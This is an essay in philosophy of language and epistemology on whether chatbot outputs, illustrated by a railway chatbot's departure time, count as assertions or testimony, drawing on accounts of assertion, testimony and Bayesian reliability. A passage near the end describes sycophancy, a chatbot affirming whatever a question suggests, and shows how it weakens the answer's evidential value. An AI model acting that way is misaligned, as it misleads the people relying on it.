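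When Hattiangadi and Schoubye discuss "tall", which needs a comparison with some group, they assume that the model isn't "piggy-backing" on the user's prompt. But a chatbot that answers the traveller usually does rely on her prompt. Her question settles which station and night she means, just as it would if she had asked the clerk. If an answer can take these details from the question, the chatbot's sentence has a meaning and is false. It may still not be an assertion, as a recording of the clerk's voice would not be.

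### Beliefs, intentions and other minds

A person can say "N'Djamena is the capital of Chad" to test a microphone. She understands the sentence and it is true, but she hasn't asserted it. Assertion may also require some kind of attitude. That attitude can't be belief in the sentence, because liars make assertions. Bernard Williams suggested in 1973 that assertion is tied to "deciding to say something which does or does not mirror what you believe". On that view, an asserter needs at least the capacity to believe or disbelieve what she says and an intention to say it.

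Williams and Bayne reply that beliefs and intentions may not be all or nothing. Many philosophers already place some animals, small children and people with delusions between having them and lacking them, and models may belong there too. Researchers have found patterns in models' internal activity that distinguish true statements from false ones. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark also tested whether such a pattern affects what a model does or is only a by-product. When they shifted the activity of two Llama models in one direction, the models treated false statements as true, and shifting it the other way made them treat true statements as false. For intentions, Williams and Bayne cite work by Eric Todd and colleagues on "function vectors", compact internal states that stand for a task, such as naming a country's capital. Researchers can trigger or interrupt the task by manipulating these states.

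The evidence that models have beliefs is better than the evidence that they have intentions. If a similar intervention on the railway's chatbot could change its answer from 22:10 to 21:50, its answer would depend on something like a belief about the train. A function vector for "give the departure time" would show only that the model has a state that directs it to produce a time. Such a state isn't enough for assertion, since the person at the microphone also has a state that directs her to produce her sentence, but she doesn't assert it.

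Paul Grice's account of 1957 explains what she lacks, but it demands a good deal more. It requires three intentions, which for the clerk would be these:

1. He intends the traveller to believe that the last train leaves at 22:10.
2. He intends her to recognise that he intends this.
3. He intends her to believe it partly because she recognises this.

If a clerk secretly left a timetable where she would find it, he would have only the first intention. If he openly handed it to her, he would also have the second, but he would expect her to believe the timetable whatever she thought of his intentions. He asks her to rely on him only when he tells her the time. Robert Stalnaker's account similarly requires speakers to keep track of what everyone in the conversation takes for granted.

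Whether models can reason about minds in this way is uncertain. According to Williams and Bayne, early results were encouraging, but more detailed studies from 2023 and 2024 found the ability brittle at best. Newer models may well do better. A sounder reply is that Grice's conditions are too strict even for people. Children under three probably don't meet them, and research on adult conversation suggests that speakers often use shortcuts. A clerk who has answered the same question sixty times in an evening probably isn't forming intentions about whether passengers recognise his intentions, yet he still tells the next one when the train leaves. Williams and Bayne suggest that a weaker form of assertion might need only some sensitivity to what the audience knows and needs. A chatbot shows some of this sensitivity when it asks which station the traveller is leaving from.

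### Norms and keeping score

Philosophers who define assertion by its norms disagree about what those norms are. The knowledge norm permits asserting only what one knows, the belief norm only what one believes, the justification norm only what one has adequate grounds for, and the truth norm only what is true. Four versions of the clerk example show how these norms differ.

| Why the clerk says "22:10" | Truth | Belief | Justification | Knowledge |
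|---|---|---|---|---|
| He believes a correct timetable | Kept | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| He believes an official timetable with a misprint; the train leaves at 21:50 | Broken | Kept | Kept | Broken |
| He trusts a hunch that happens to be right | Kept | Kept | Broken | Broken |
| He has a correct timetable but irrationally refuses to believe it | Kept | Broken | Kept | Broken |

If a chatbot has no beliefs, it can never satisfy the belief norm, or the knowledge norm if knowledge requires belief, as most philosophers think. Then either everything it states breaks these norms or the norms don't apply to it. DeVilling takes the first view. When a model with no access to a calendar produces "The meeting is at 3 PM", DeVilling counts this as an assertion that claims knowledge, and criticizes the model for making it without justification. But this criticism presupposes that the model is subject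 to the norm. Peter Pagin, whom Williams and Bayne quote, compares assertion to chess, which nobody can play unless its rules are in force. A toddler who pushes a pawn sideways isn't playing chess, so she hasn't broken its rules.

A norm might apply to a speaker only if she understands it, or only if she intentionally commits herself to it. On understanding, Williams and Bayne again argue that chatbots largely behave as the norms require, so they probably encode them at least implicitly, and that it isn't clear human speakers need more than an implicit grasp. This argument works less well for commitment, since a system can follow a pattern without committing itself to anything.

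Robert Brandom's account of assertion focuses on that undertaking. He describes conversation as a game in which each participant keeps score of everyone's commitments, including their own, and of which commitments each person is entitled to. When the clerk gives the time as 22:10, the traveller records him as committed to that time and to what follows from it, including that a passenger who arrives at 22:00 can catch the train. She is also entitled to repeat the claim to a friend and to refer the friend's doubts back to the clerk. If he adds that the station closes at 21:55, she records a conflict, and he has to explain it or withdraw one of the claims.

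*Asymmetric Communication (2026)* applies this account to language models and concludes that people assess models' outputs in the game while the models keep no score. One could object that a chatbot does something similar within a conversation, since the earlier text remains part of its input and it often detects a conflict between 22:10 and 21:50. But on this view a better memory wouldn't settle whether a model has normative standing, because the paper treats that standing as a status people confer within their practices, not as a capacity of the system.

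If people confer the status, they could presumably confer it on a chatbot. They already treat companies as committed to what they have said. On one view, this makes sense only if there is some way to make the speaker lose something by breaking a commitment.

### Sanctions and a thermometer that recalibrates itself

This is where the sanction requirement of Butlin and Viebahn comes in. They derive it from the nature of assertion as a social practice governed by norms. As Williams and Bayne set out the account, a speaker is open to sanctions only if three conditions hold:

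- Hearers keep track of the speaker's credibility.
- The speaker is sensitive to the fact that they do.
- Losing credibility is bad for the speaker.

The clerk meets all three conditions. Regular passengers learn whether he is reliable, he knows this, and a reputation for sending people to empty platforms would embarrass him and might get him fired. Chatbots meet the condition about hearers, since people can record how often a chatbot is right. Butlin and Viebahn think that some chatbots may also be sensitive to their credibility, because human ratings shape their dispositions during fine-tuning. But this resembles the clerk's sensitivity only loosely, because the raters are seldom the people who later use the chatbot. The traveller's complaint doesn't change the model unless the company uses it in later training.

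Butlin and Viebahn argue that even advanced chatbots fail the last condition, which they illustrate with a thermometer. Suppose it has a button for reporting inaccurate readings, and that after enough reports it automatically cleans and recalibrates itself. It still isn't plausible that the thermometer makes assertions or that pressing the button sanctions it, because recalibration isn't bad for the thermometer. Something can be bad only for a thing that has interests. Butlin and Viebahn think having interests would probably require being conscious, or caring about some property of oneself or one's surroundings. They see little reason to think that current chatbots do either.

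Butlin and Viebahn require only that others be capable of sanctioning the speaker, so people who escape sanctions can still make assertions. A clerk who gives careless answers on his last day before retirement doesn't risk his career, but he still cares what people think of him, so others could sanction him even if no passenger ever complains. The requirement also preserves Peirce's idea that hearers can rely on an asserter because the asserter has something to lose.

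A harder question is whether the interest has to belong to the system that produces the words. If the railway's chatbot loses credibility by often being wrong, the railway loses customers. Butlin and Viebahn allow that people can use AI systems to make proxy assertions, but the assertion would then be the railway's, not the chatbot's. A future system that cared about something its reputation could affect would meet the account's last condition, although it would still be hard to establish that a machine cares about anything.

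### Respect between speakers

Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, reaches the same conclusion from the ethics of conversation. His central notion is "discursive respect", a disposition to give proper weight to a conversational partner's goal when deciding what to say, and to act accordingly. The clerk shows this respect if he considers that the traveller wants to get home and so takes care to give her the right time.

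Almotahari holds that respect of this kind creates an obligation. In a joint activity that depends on cooperation, anyone who benefits from a partner's respect and does not return it is taking advantage. In his example, someone at a station asks a lost-looking stranger whether he needs help. The stranger begins to explain, but the questioner cuts him off, says he was just curious and wishes him luck. The questioner's behaviour strikes us as rude and linguistically incompetent, because he opened an exchange and then refused to do his part.

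Almotahari argues that current models can't assert because they can't cooperate in conversation. He starts from the observation that a user who closes the browser tab while a chatbot is still generating its answer owes the chatbot no explanation or apology. If chatbots had discursive respect for us, we would owe them the same respect in return, so he infers that they don't have it and therefore can't be cooperative speakers. He then argues that an asserter must be able to pass on knowledge in the way that ideal assertions do, which requires the ability to cooperate.

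This would also answer a challenge from Ori Freiman and Boaz Miller. They ask why an airport announcement should be an assertion when an employee makes it but not when a computer makes it through the same loudspeaker, since passengers seem to learn from both in the same way. Almotahari denies that passengers learn from both in the same way, because a computer can pass on knowledge as a reliable clock does, but not by giving its word. He also compares people who feel they ought to be polite to chatbots to players who feel uneasy when a video game rewards cruelty to a virtual dog. The players know the dog isn't real, but the pretence still affects their feelings.

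The weak point is the step from what we owe a chatbot to what dispositions it has. Closing the tab may be harmless simply because a chatbot has no feelings to hurt. If so, the chatbot might still be disposed to weigh the traveller's goal and answer accordingly, which is how Almotahari defines discursive respect. He replies that the disposition must be of a kind that can place a partner under an obligation, and he suggests that this depends on being vulnerable to a certain kind of harm. But then chatbots are excluded because they lack that vulnerability, much as Butlin and Viebahn exclude them because they lack interests, and the argument adds little to theirs.

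Almotahari's conclusion is also limited to a technical sense of "assertion", a cooperative way of passing on knowledge, and he grants that the everyday word covers more. Very young children make assertions only in the everyday sense, because adults manage conversations with them instead of expecting them to cooperate. His argument does not rule out that a chatbot's sentence about the train is an assertion in that everyday sense.

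### Moore's paradox as a test

Experiments can also show how far models have picked up the norms of assertion. The philosopher G. E. Moore observed in 1942 that nobody can sensibly assert "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is". The sentence doesn't contradict itself, because it often rains without our knowing, and one can sensibly say the same of someone else or of oneself in the past. The usual explanation is that someone who asserts the sentence represents herself as believing that it is raining and then denies that she believes it. If so, the absurdity comes from asserting the sentence and should disappear when the speaker is doing something else with the words.

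Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, tested this on eleven open-weight models, which anyone can download, and on Claude Haiku 5.5. An imaginary speaker stated one of 200 simple propositions, such as "The side gate is closed", and added "but I don't believe that" (Moore's sentence), "but that's okay" (a coherent sentence) or "but it isn't" (a contradiction). The models had to judge whether what the speaker said made sense. Overall, they accepted the coherent sentence most often and the contradiction least often, with Moore's sentence in between, which is also how people rank them. Rewording Moore's sentence didn't make any family of models accept it more often, so the models weren't just recognising a familiar string.

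The researchers then changed the situation. A teacher asks each pupil to read out the sentence on a worksheet and add a comment. Robin's worksheet has "The side gate is closed", and she says "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that". This is sensible because she is only reading out the first part. As controls, the researchers used the coherent sentence to test whether the classroom setting makes any sentence more acceptable, and "It's my turn, but I don't believe that" to test whether the setting excuses a Moorean sentence that Robin isn't reading out.

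| What Robin says | Change in acceptance, models reasoning first | Change in acceptance, no reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Moore's sentence, first part read aloud | +53 points | +40 points |
| Coherent sentence | +6 points | +15 points |
| "It's my turn, but I don't believe that" | −4 points | +10 points |

Most of the increase therefore depends on whether Robin is reading or asserting. On this evidence, most of the models distinguish the two in someone else's speech.

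A model could do so by working out what a speaker in Robin's position would say, or by applying a rule it has learned about such sentences. To separate these possibilities, Zheng and colleagues used a standard model of communication in which a listener reasons about a speaker:

L(s | u) ∝ P(s) × S(u | s)

Here *S(u | s)* is the probability that a speaker in situation *s* would say *u*, *P(s)* is how likely the situation was to begin with, and *L(s | u)* is the probability the listener gives to *s* after hearing *u*. If the speaker would never say *u* in some situation, the product is zero, so the listener should rule that situation out. The researchers described twelve situations and asked each model what Robin would say in each. Separately, they asked which situations she might be in if she had said Moore's sentence.

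In one situation, Robin has good engineering evidence that a glass skywalk is safe but can't bring herself to believe it. Nearly all the models accepted that she would call it unsafe, which follows the belief norm but goes against her evidence. Most also ruled out her saying Moore's sentence, "The skywalk is safe, but I don't believe it is". But when given that sentence first, many of these models accepted her situation as a possible explanation for it. Of the situations in which a model ruled out Robin's using Moore's sentence, it accepted between 2% and 34% as possible explanations when it started from the sentence, depending on the model family. When the models reasoned before answering, the range rose to between 27% and 58%. The Qwen models and Haiku also mentioned Moore by name in more than 89% of their written reasoning, which suggests that they were recalling the paradox from philosophy.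 Zheng and colleagues caution that such reasoning may not reflect how a model reached its answer, and that larger commercial models may behave differently.

These results support Williams and Bayne's claim that models encode something of the norms of assertion. They show less about whether a model asserts anything, because every question was about Robin. Even when the models acted as speakers, they were predicting what she would say. A model can recognise that Robin has vouched for her belief without vouching for anything itself when it produces "The last train leaves at 22:10", just as a spectator can know the rules of chess without playing. To learn about the model's own statements, researchers would have to compare them with its internal states, for example by checking whether it still gives 22:10 when those states mark the time as false.

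Moore's sentence can also be used to test how people hear a chatbot. If the clerk said "The last train leaves at 22:10, but I have no beliefs about trains", the traveller would think he was joking or unwell. If the chatbot added the same remark, the traveller might well take it for an ordinary disclaimer and still use the time. Robin's comment is acceptable in the classroom because she is only reading. If the chatbot's disclaimer is acceptable too, the traveller may not be hearing its sentence as a full assertion.

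### A wider concept or a partial one

Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever suspect that the objections depend on current accounts of assertion that are "parochial" and "too anthropocentric" because they include accidental features of human communication. They predict that philosophers who set those features aside would find a notion of assertion that fits AI systems. Leighton has a similar worry about theories built around human speakers. On such an account, the chatbot might assert that the last train leaves at 22:10, just as the clerk does.

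Williams and Bayne object that Cappelen and Dever neither construct the new theory nor show that it would improve on the old ones. Its appeal would also depend on which features of the old theories it dropped. Little would be lost by dropping Grice's layered intentions, since a tired clerk can make an assertion without them. If the theory dropped the idea that an asserter takes on responsibility for what he says, the chatbot would qualify. But its assertions would not give the traveller a speaker who has to explain himself or withdraw, as the clerk's do, so she would need another word for assertions that carry this responsibility.

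Williams and Bayne prefer to keep the demanding concept of assertion and add a weaker one, proto-assertion. They compare learning to speak with learning to walk. A child who takes a few unsteady steps isn't yet a walker, but she is no longer just a crawler. Similarly, a toddler who answers "zoo!" comes close to making an assertion. She may only partly understand her words, she has a limited grasp of other minds, and losing credibility isn't bad for her in any robust sense. But she can learn from correction, as when an adult tells her that the animal in the picture is a rhinoceros, not a dinosaur. Williams and Bayne therefore class her as a *proto-asserter*.

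Williams and Bayne think that chatbots are also proto-asserters, though with a different profile from toddlers. A chatbot may understand many words better than a toddler does and is far better at defending what it has produced, but they find it plausible that toddlers are closer to full assertion. They treat each of the four objections as evidence that a feature of assertion is partly present. They treat Butlin and Viebahn's result in the same way, since one would expect a proto-asserter to meet only some of the conditions, and chatbots meet two out of three.

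The recalibrating thermometer meets the same two conditions, which threatens to make the category trivial. Williams and Bayne reply that the thermometer lacks nearly everything else. It can't explain its readings or switch between stating and pretending, and it has no internal states that resemble beliefs. They say that if engineers added these features one by one, we would become less sure that the thermometer wasn't even a proto-asserter. This seems right, and it shows that the category covers a wide range of systems and has no clear lower limit.

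Mitchell Green and Jan Michel reject such categories. They doubt that it makes sense to perform a speech act partly or to some degree, since someone has either promised or not. The evidence about children doesn't fully answer this objection, because it shows that the *capacities* behind assertion develop gradually, and even a poor swimmer either crosses the river or doesn't. Still, "proto-assertion" is a useful description of what the chatbot does. It explains why it seems wrong to say flatly that the chatbot asserts or that it doesn't, and why people find it natural to correct a chatbot but odd to blame one.

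The traveller, however, needs a yes-or-no answer about whether anyone is committed to the 22:10 and owes her grounds or a withdrawal. When a toddler gets something wrong, an adult is usually there to correct her, which helps her become a speaker who will one day answer for herself. Correcting the chatbot may improve its next reply, but it won't turn the chatbot into such a speaker, and calling its statement a "proto-assertion" leaves open whether anyone responsible is there to correct it.

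## Whether readers can rely on a model's output as testimony

A traveller who takes a clerk's word that her train leaves at 22:10 doesn't first examine his beliefs or intentions. So even if a chatbot's sentence falls short of a full assertion, she may still be able to learn from it when her train leaves. According to Faria (2024), in *Can Conversational AIs Testify?*, the orthodox view among philosophers is that a source can testify only if it has beliefs, intends to testify and is a responsible agent. On this view, a chatbot is at most an instrument, like a thermometer. Whether the view is right, and how much a reader loses if it is, depends on what makes it reasonable to believe people.

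### Why we may believe what others tell us

*Reductionism*, which goes back to David Hume, holds that a hearer needs positive reasons to think a speaker's testimony is reliable, and that these reasons must not rest on testimony. She must also have no unanswered reason for doubt. The view reduces testimony to perception, memory and inference. The traveller hears the clerk, remembers that station staff have usually been right, and infers that the train leaves at 22:10.

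As the entry on testimony in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, global reductionists ask for evidence that people generally tell the truth, while local reductionists ask for evidence about this speaker on this occasion. The global version risks being circular, since we mostly check one person's word against another's. It also treats testimony as all one kind, although a friend may be an excellent source on her own taste in music and a poor one on politics. The local version has trouble with the visitor who asks a stranger the way to his hotel, because he knows almost nothing about the stranger, and with three-year-olds, who haven't lived long enough to check their parents' record.

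Under local reductionism, the traveller may believe the chatbot's sentence if she has evidence that the chatbot is accurate about departure times, for example because she has used it for months and the trains left when it predicted. Whether the chatbot believes anything is irrelevant. But neither a general chatbot's skill with recipes nor its confident wording gives her much evidence that it is accurate about trains.

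*Anti-reductionism*, which goes back to Thomas Reid, gives hearers a default right to believe what people tell them unless they have reason to think it false or unlikely. Reid based this right on people's natural tendency to tell the truth and believe what they hear, and on their having some sense of when not to trust a speaker. Critics reply that a default right permits gullibility. In an example from the philosopher Jennifer Lackey, aliens drop a notebook, written in what appears to be English, with an account of hungry tigers eating some of their friends. The finder has no particular reason to doubt the account, but believing it would seem irrational.

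The chatbot seems closer to the notebook than to the stranger on the street. Next-word training doesn't give a model the tendency to tell the truth that Reid attributed to people, and fluent text gives readers few of the signs they would use to detect a shifty or hesitant speaker. Basing a default right to believe chatbots on their general accuracy would make evidence of accuracy the justification, as reductionists say it should be. Anyone who has heard that chatbots invent facts also has a reason for doubt, and the default right lapses until something answers that doubt.

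The *assurance view* of Richard Moran and Edward Hinchman holds that a speaker's word is more than evidence. When the clerk tells the traveller the time, he offers himself as its guarantor and invites her to trust him. Hinchman's analysis has the same layers of intention as Grice's, but the clerk intends to give her a reason to believe what he says, and she gains that reason directly by recognising his intention. A fingerprint in an ice-cream shop is evidence that someone was there whether or not he meant to leave it, but nobody can give an assurance by accident. Supporters conclude that an assurance is a different kind of reason from evidence. If nobody gives an assurance through the chatbot, its sentence offers no reason of this kind. Even if the chatbot were always right, its sentence would only be evidence, like a thermometer reading.

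Lackey objects with a case of eavesdropping. Suppose another passenger overhears the clerk, but he has given her no assurance. If she knows as much about him as the traveller does, she seems to have equally good grounds for believing that the train leaves at 22:10, so the assurance apparently adds nothing to them. A defender could reply that only the traveller can later go back and complain, "You told me 22:10." But this suggests that an assurance mainly gives the hearer a claim on the speaker and does little to support the belief. The chatbot's user would then be in the eavesdropper's position, because she may have excellent grounds for her belief even though nobody has given her an assurance.

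Lackey herself holds that we learn from speakers' words rather than from their beliefs. She imagines Stella, a creationist teacher who has read the textbooks on evolution but doesn't believe them. Stella tells her class that *Homo sapiens* evolved from *Homo erectus*, and her pupils come to know something that she doesn't know herself. Lackey distinguishes two senses of "testimony". In *speaker testimony*, a speaker reasonably intends an act of communication to convey some information. In *hearer testimony*, a hearer reasonably takes it to convey that information, whatever the speaker intended. For example, Sylvia Plath's diaries, published after her death, can inform readers even if she never meant anyone to see them.

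The train sentence looks like hearer testimony if the traveller can reasonably take it as information and it counts as an act of communication. But Freiman (2024), in *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony*, points out that Lackey reserves testimony for persons because they have intentions, desires and goals. Stella's case doesn't obviously support this restriction. Her pupils learn from her because what she says reliably matches the textbook, and a chatbot's sentences might match a live timetable just as reliably. The restriction makes more sense when something goes wrong, because a parent can ask Stella why she taught the lesson as she did.

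### The argument for a testimony gap

Sparrow and Flenady (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, defend a strict version of the orthodox view. Their main argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. To assert something is to perform an act for which one is responsible.
2. Machines cannot be responsible for what they do.
3. Therefore machines cannot assert anything, and their outputs cannot be testimony.

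Sparrow and Flenady conclude that a machine's outputs are "evidentially worthless" unless a human being vouches for the machine or for them. The name "testimony gap" echoes "responsibility gap", the worry that when a machine does harm, nobody may fit the conditions for blame. They suggest that these may be the same gap described in two ways. A system that only gave soldiers information, in the form of lists of targets that they then attacked as a matter of routine, would be just as troubling as the killing machines that debates about autonomous weapons concentrate on.

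The first premise comes from Robert Brandom, who treats assertions as commitments that speakers and hearers keep track of. Sparrow and Flenady stress that these commitments extend to action. In one of Brandom's examples, a two-year-old confidently announces that the house is on fire, but she isn't going to grab her favourite toy and run. Since she doesn't grasp what her words commit her to doing, she can't really mean them, and others need not take them seriously. Hearers also praise and criticise adults for their claims, stop consulting people who are careless, and punish professionals for gross errors. Claims are therefore open to moral assessment, as other acts are.

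Sparrow and Flenady base their second premise, that machines can't be responsible, on a near-consensus in AI ethics. They explain this by reference to remorse and punishment, but stress that their argument works with any other explanation.

The argument may use "responsible" in two senses. In the first premise, it means having to justify a claim when challenged. In the second, it means being a full moral agent, whom others can properly blame and punish. A seven-year-old isn't a full moral agent, but if she tells her father that a parcel has arrived, he can take her word for it, and she can tell him how she knows. If her limited responsibility is enough for testimony, Sparrow and Flenady have to show that machines lack even that much. They could reply that a child can already feel ashamed of a lie and is learning to answer to other people, whereas current chatbots can correct a claim without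 taking responsibility for it. This contrast is plausible, but it is an additional argument that doesn't follow from the consensus that machines aren't full moral agents.

### Brandom's parrot

Brandom illustrates the difference between an instrument reading and a claim with a parrot that has learned to squawk "That is red" reliably when it sees something red. An observer can infer from the squawk that something red is in view, because the two occur together, just as a photocell responds to light of certain frequencies. When a person says that something is red, the hearer can also adopt the claim and use it as a premise. The speaker has committed herself to the thing being coloured and not green, whereas the parrot works at most as a measuring instrument that attaches labels.

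The traveller could use the chatbot as the observer uses the parrot. She would reason that it has produced "22:10", that trains usually leave at the times it produces, and that the last train therefore probably leaves at 22:10. When the clerk tells her the time, she can start from the claim that the train leaves at 22:10 and conclude that she has time for dessert. If a friend doubts the time, she can refer the friend to the clerk, whereas with the chatbot she has to defend its reliability herself.

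According to Sparrow and Flenady, AI outputs are like the parrot's squawks and have no conceptual content. They acknowledge that ChatGPT can sometimes report that red things are coloured and not green, which no parrot does. They reply that it can't stop when a traffic light turns red, and that nobody can hold it responsible if it fails to stop. The point about stopping is weak, because software can be connected to things it controls. A railway's chatbot could refuse to sell a ticket for a train that has already left. The point about responsibility remains, but it is the second premise of the original argument, so the parrot comparison gives that premise no independent support.

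The parrot comparison also doesn't limit what a reader can come to know. Once the traveller has inferred that the train leaves at 22:10, she can draw the same conclusions from that belief as if the clerk had told her, but no one else has undertaken to defend it.

### Vouching for a machine

Sparrow and Flenady propose that this missing party is a person who vouches for the machine, which means accepting responsibility for the reliability of its outputs. Other people may then use the outputs to justify their own beliefs, because they can ask that person for reasons. Sparrow and Flenady think few people have noticed the testimony gap because someone has almost always vouched for a machine before we rely on it. On this account, a passenger who believes the platform clock is relying on the people who maintain it.

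Someone who vouches for a machine normally needs some way to tell whether it is working properly. She may not need to explain how it works if she has observed it to be reliable over time and her peers respect her judgment. Her standing also depends on social facts, such as membership of a professional association. A manager at the railway who compares the chatbot's answers with the timetable every morning would be well placed to vouch for its departure times, but not for its advice on flying with a heart condition.

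Even someone well placed to vouch for a system can't settle every question about its use. Sparrow and Flenady give the example of predictive policing, in which software helps police decide where to look for crime. An engineer may be able to testify that the system works reliably. But if police use its outputs to justify arrests in a minority community they have long over-policed, engineers alone can't settle whether the police should keep using it.

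Sparrow and Flenady argue that vouching can never fully close the gap, which can only be "plastered over". If the 22:10 turns out to be wrong, the manager can say that the chatbot produced it, but that is at best an excuse. To justify relying on the chatbot, she must give reasons for thinking it reliable, and she remains responsible. In many other cases, the person vouching can do little to check the outputs, perhaps because people turned to the machine for answers they couldn't work out themselves. The public may then unjustly hold someone responsible for claims that she never made and couldn't have defended. Finally, a community that accepts a machine's outputs may later decide that doing so was irresponsible, much as judges in a common-law system may revise earlier decisions.

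Communities also change their minds about which experts to trust, so the possibility of revision doesn't distinguish machines from people. A more specific reason for the gap is that vouching for a machine's reliability is different from vouching for a particular sentence. If the manager tells passengers that the chatbot gives the right time in 98 cases out of 100, her statement can be true even on the night the chatbot sends the traveller to an empty platform. The clerk vouched for the 22:10 itself. To do the same, the manager would have to check the chatbot's sentence and adopt it, which would make it her own testimony.

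### What a reader can learn from a reading

A machine's output can be evidence for a reader who knows the machine's record, so "evidentially worthless" is too strong. Sparrow and Flenady themselves allow that a person may observe a machine's outputs, conclude that they track something, and form beliefs on that basis, as long as she takes responsibility for doing so. How much she can learn from an output depends on how often the machine is right and how likely the claim was before she consulted it.

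The entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions work by Alvin Goldman and others that applies Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating probabilities on new evidence, to testimony. The same calculation works for an instrument. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the traveller asks a chatbot yes-or-no questions, and that it affirms a claim 90% of the time when the claim is true and 10% of the time when it is false. If she gave the claim a probability of P beforehand (her "prior"), its probability after the chatbot affirms it is

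0.9P / (0.9P + 0.1(1 − P))

A reader may half remember that the last train leaves at either 22:10 or 21:50 and think the two equally likely. If she asks whether it leaves at 22:10 and the chatbot answers yes, the probability of 22:10 rises from 50% to 0.45/(0.45 + 0.05), or 90%.

Now suppose she has heard a rumour of an extra train at 00:40, which she thinks only 5% likely. If the chatbot affirms it, the probability rises to 0.045/(0.045 + 0.095), or about 32%. Of 1,000 such rumours, 50 are true and 950 are false. The chatbot affirms 45 of the true ones and 95 of the false ones, so only 45 of the 140 rumours it affirms are true. A traveller who concluded from the chatbot's 90% accuracy that the extra train was 90% likely would greatly overestimate its likelihood.

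A second source can help a great deal if it is independent, meaning it is no more likely to be wrong when the first source is wrong. Suppose she asks a guard who is as accurate as the chatbot and has his own information. On average, he would affirm 40.5 of the 45 true rumours and 9.5 of the 95 false ones, so the probability that a rumour is true if both affirm it is 40.5/50, or 81%.

Asking the same chatbot again is much less informative. If it got the rumour from an old web page in its training data, that page will still influence the second answer. Suppose the second answer repeats the first nine times out of ten and is independent the rest of the time. After one affirmation, a second would follow 99% of the time if the rumour is true and 91% of the time if it is false, so the second affirmation gives her little extra evidence that the rumour is true.

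| How often the second answer just repeats the first | Chance of a second "yes" if the claim is true | Chance of a second "yes" if it is false | Probability of the claim after two (prior 5%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never (independent source) | 90% | 10% | 81% |
| Half the time | 95% | 55% | 45% |
| Nine times in ten | 99% | 91% | 34% |
| Always | 100% | 100% | 32% |

Two chatbots from different companies may fall somewhere in the middle of the table, because they may have learned from many of the same pages. Agreement between independent sources is even stronger evidence when the traveller asks an open question, such as when the last train leaves, because two sources with unrelated errors would rarely give the same wrong time.

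The wording of a question also matters. Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, a master's thesis on AI and the theory of knowledge, mentions sycophancy among the features that bear on whether people may rely on a model. Suppose a chatbot tends to agree with whatever a question suggests, and so affirms false claims 40% of the time instead of 10%. Its affirmation would then raise the probability of a claim from 50% to only 69%, or from 5% to only 11%.

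All these results depend on error rates that the traveller would have to find out. Ten correct answers in a row wouldn't show that the chatbot is right 90% of the time, because a chatbot that is right only 80% of the time would still get ten in a row about 11% of the time. For most subjects, she would have to rely on published tests, and so on the word of the people who ran them. This supports the more modest part of Sparrow and Flenady's case, that people who think they are relying on a machine are often relying on other people.

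### What is missing without a speaker

Human witnesses can also make the same errors. In an example from the 2025 essay *LLM-generated text is not testimony*, David wants to ostracise Alice because Carol calls her a liar and Bob calls her a cheat. If Carol and Bob both got this from Eve, David has only one source, and he can find this out by asking each of them how they know. The essay argues that a model's text largely prevents readers from tracing claims in this way, because it consists of unsourced summaries of what looks like a consensus. A chatbot that links to the current timetable partly avoids this problem, since the traveller can check the timetable herself.

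In an article for Communications of the ACM, Robin Hill suggests that we can at least learn from a chatbot's response what a lot of people say on a topic, which is useful to the extent that those people are coherent and diverse. She also asks whether the testifier might be the group of people who contributed the text. Groups can testify to things that no individual member believes. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the members of a United Nations commission each study one region's population, and their report combines results that no single member knew. But the commission set out to publish a joint report, whereas the people whose writing trained the chatbot never agreed to make a joint statement.

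*LLM-generated text is not testimony* emphasises two further things that readers lose when a model writes the text. The first is the writer's reputation, which gives her a stake in what she says, as Peirce also required of a speaker, and lets readers keep track of how reliable she is on different subjects. The second is the chance to ask her what she meant, which alternatives she rejected and what still puzzles her. The essay concludes that someone who publishes a model's text as if a person had written it makes readers interact with "nothing".

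This claim seems too strong for the train sentence. A traveller who knows that the chatbot is accurate about departure times gets what she wanted, and she probably doesn't care how the clerk thinks about trains. The claim is more convincing for an essay or a personal recommendation, where readers often want to know how the writer reached her view and whether she would still hold it after hearing an objection.

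### Whether theories of testimony are too human-centred

Freiman thinks that a machine that converses fits neither existing category, instrument or testifier. Accounts of instruments deal with signs such as a pointer on a dial, while accounts of testimony assume a human speaker. He says the latter require a testifier to intend to testify, to be open to assessment as a rational and responsible agent, and to be someone we can trust in the full sense, in which letting us down is a betrayal. Elizabeth Fricker, for example, calls recorded announcements of train times "fake testimony", though she accepts that a passenger who discovers that a machine produced the announcement may still have good grounds for believing it.

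Freiman doesn't claim that chatbots meet these human standards. He leaves the usual concept of testimony as it is and adds another, "AI-testimony", with the following conditions:

- The output states a proposition, or the hearer can infer one from it.
- An AI system generated the output and an algorithm delivered it, with no other person directly involved.
- The hearer experiences it in much the same way as testimony from a human being.

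A recorded announcement fails the second condition because a person composed it. If a phone reads out a text message from the traveller's brother, that is her brother's testimony. The chatbot's answer about the 22:10 meets all three conditions. Under Freiman's definition, a person gains knowledge through AI-testimony if these conditions hold and the proposition is true. This is too broad, because the traveller would gain knowledge from a model that guesses 21:50 with a 20% chance of being right and happens to be right. The definition needs a further condition about reliability, which the calculations above suggest is what a reader most needs to know.

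Christopher Green goes further and argues that machines can testify in the ordinary sense. He says that a belief we get from a machine's words can have the same content and standing as one we get from a person's, can come from the same ability in the hearer, and can feel the same. These similarities are a good reason to treat the two beliefs alike when we ask whether they are knowledge. But they don't show that the hearer has the same claim on the source, which is essential to testimony according to the assurance view and to Sparrow and Flenady.

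Bell objects that new definitions do little to help us decide when to rely on a chatbot, and that they may exclude interesting cases. He imagines a student who generates several essays with language models and submits one. Her professor realises that a model wrote it but still learns something about Soviet media from it. Because the student selected the essay, it might not count as AI-testimony under Freiman's definition.

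Bell proposes that we reason about an AI system *as if* it were a human testifier, without claiming that it is one. He adapts Mary Hesse's account of analogies in science. One system is a good guide to another if the two share certain features, those features explain the property we are interested in, and no known difference between the systems undermines that explanation. For example, someone choosing between two human experts can consider their track records, their biases and whether other experts agree with them. Bell thinks the same considerations apply to a choice between two AI systems, because they bear on which source is more likely to be right, even though the systems lack beliefs and sincerity.

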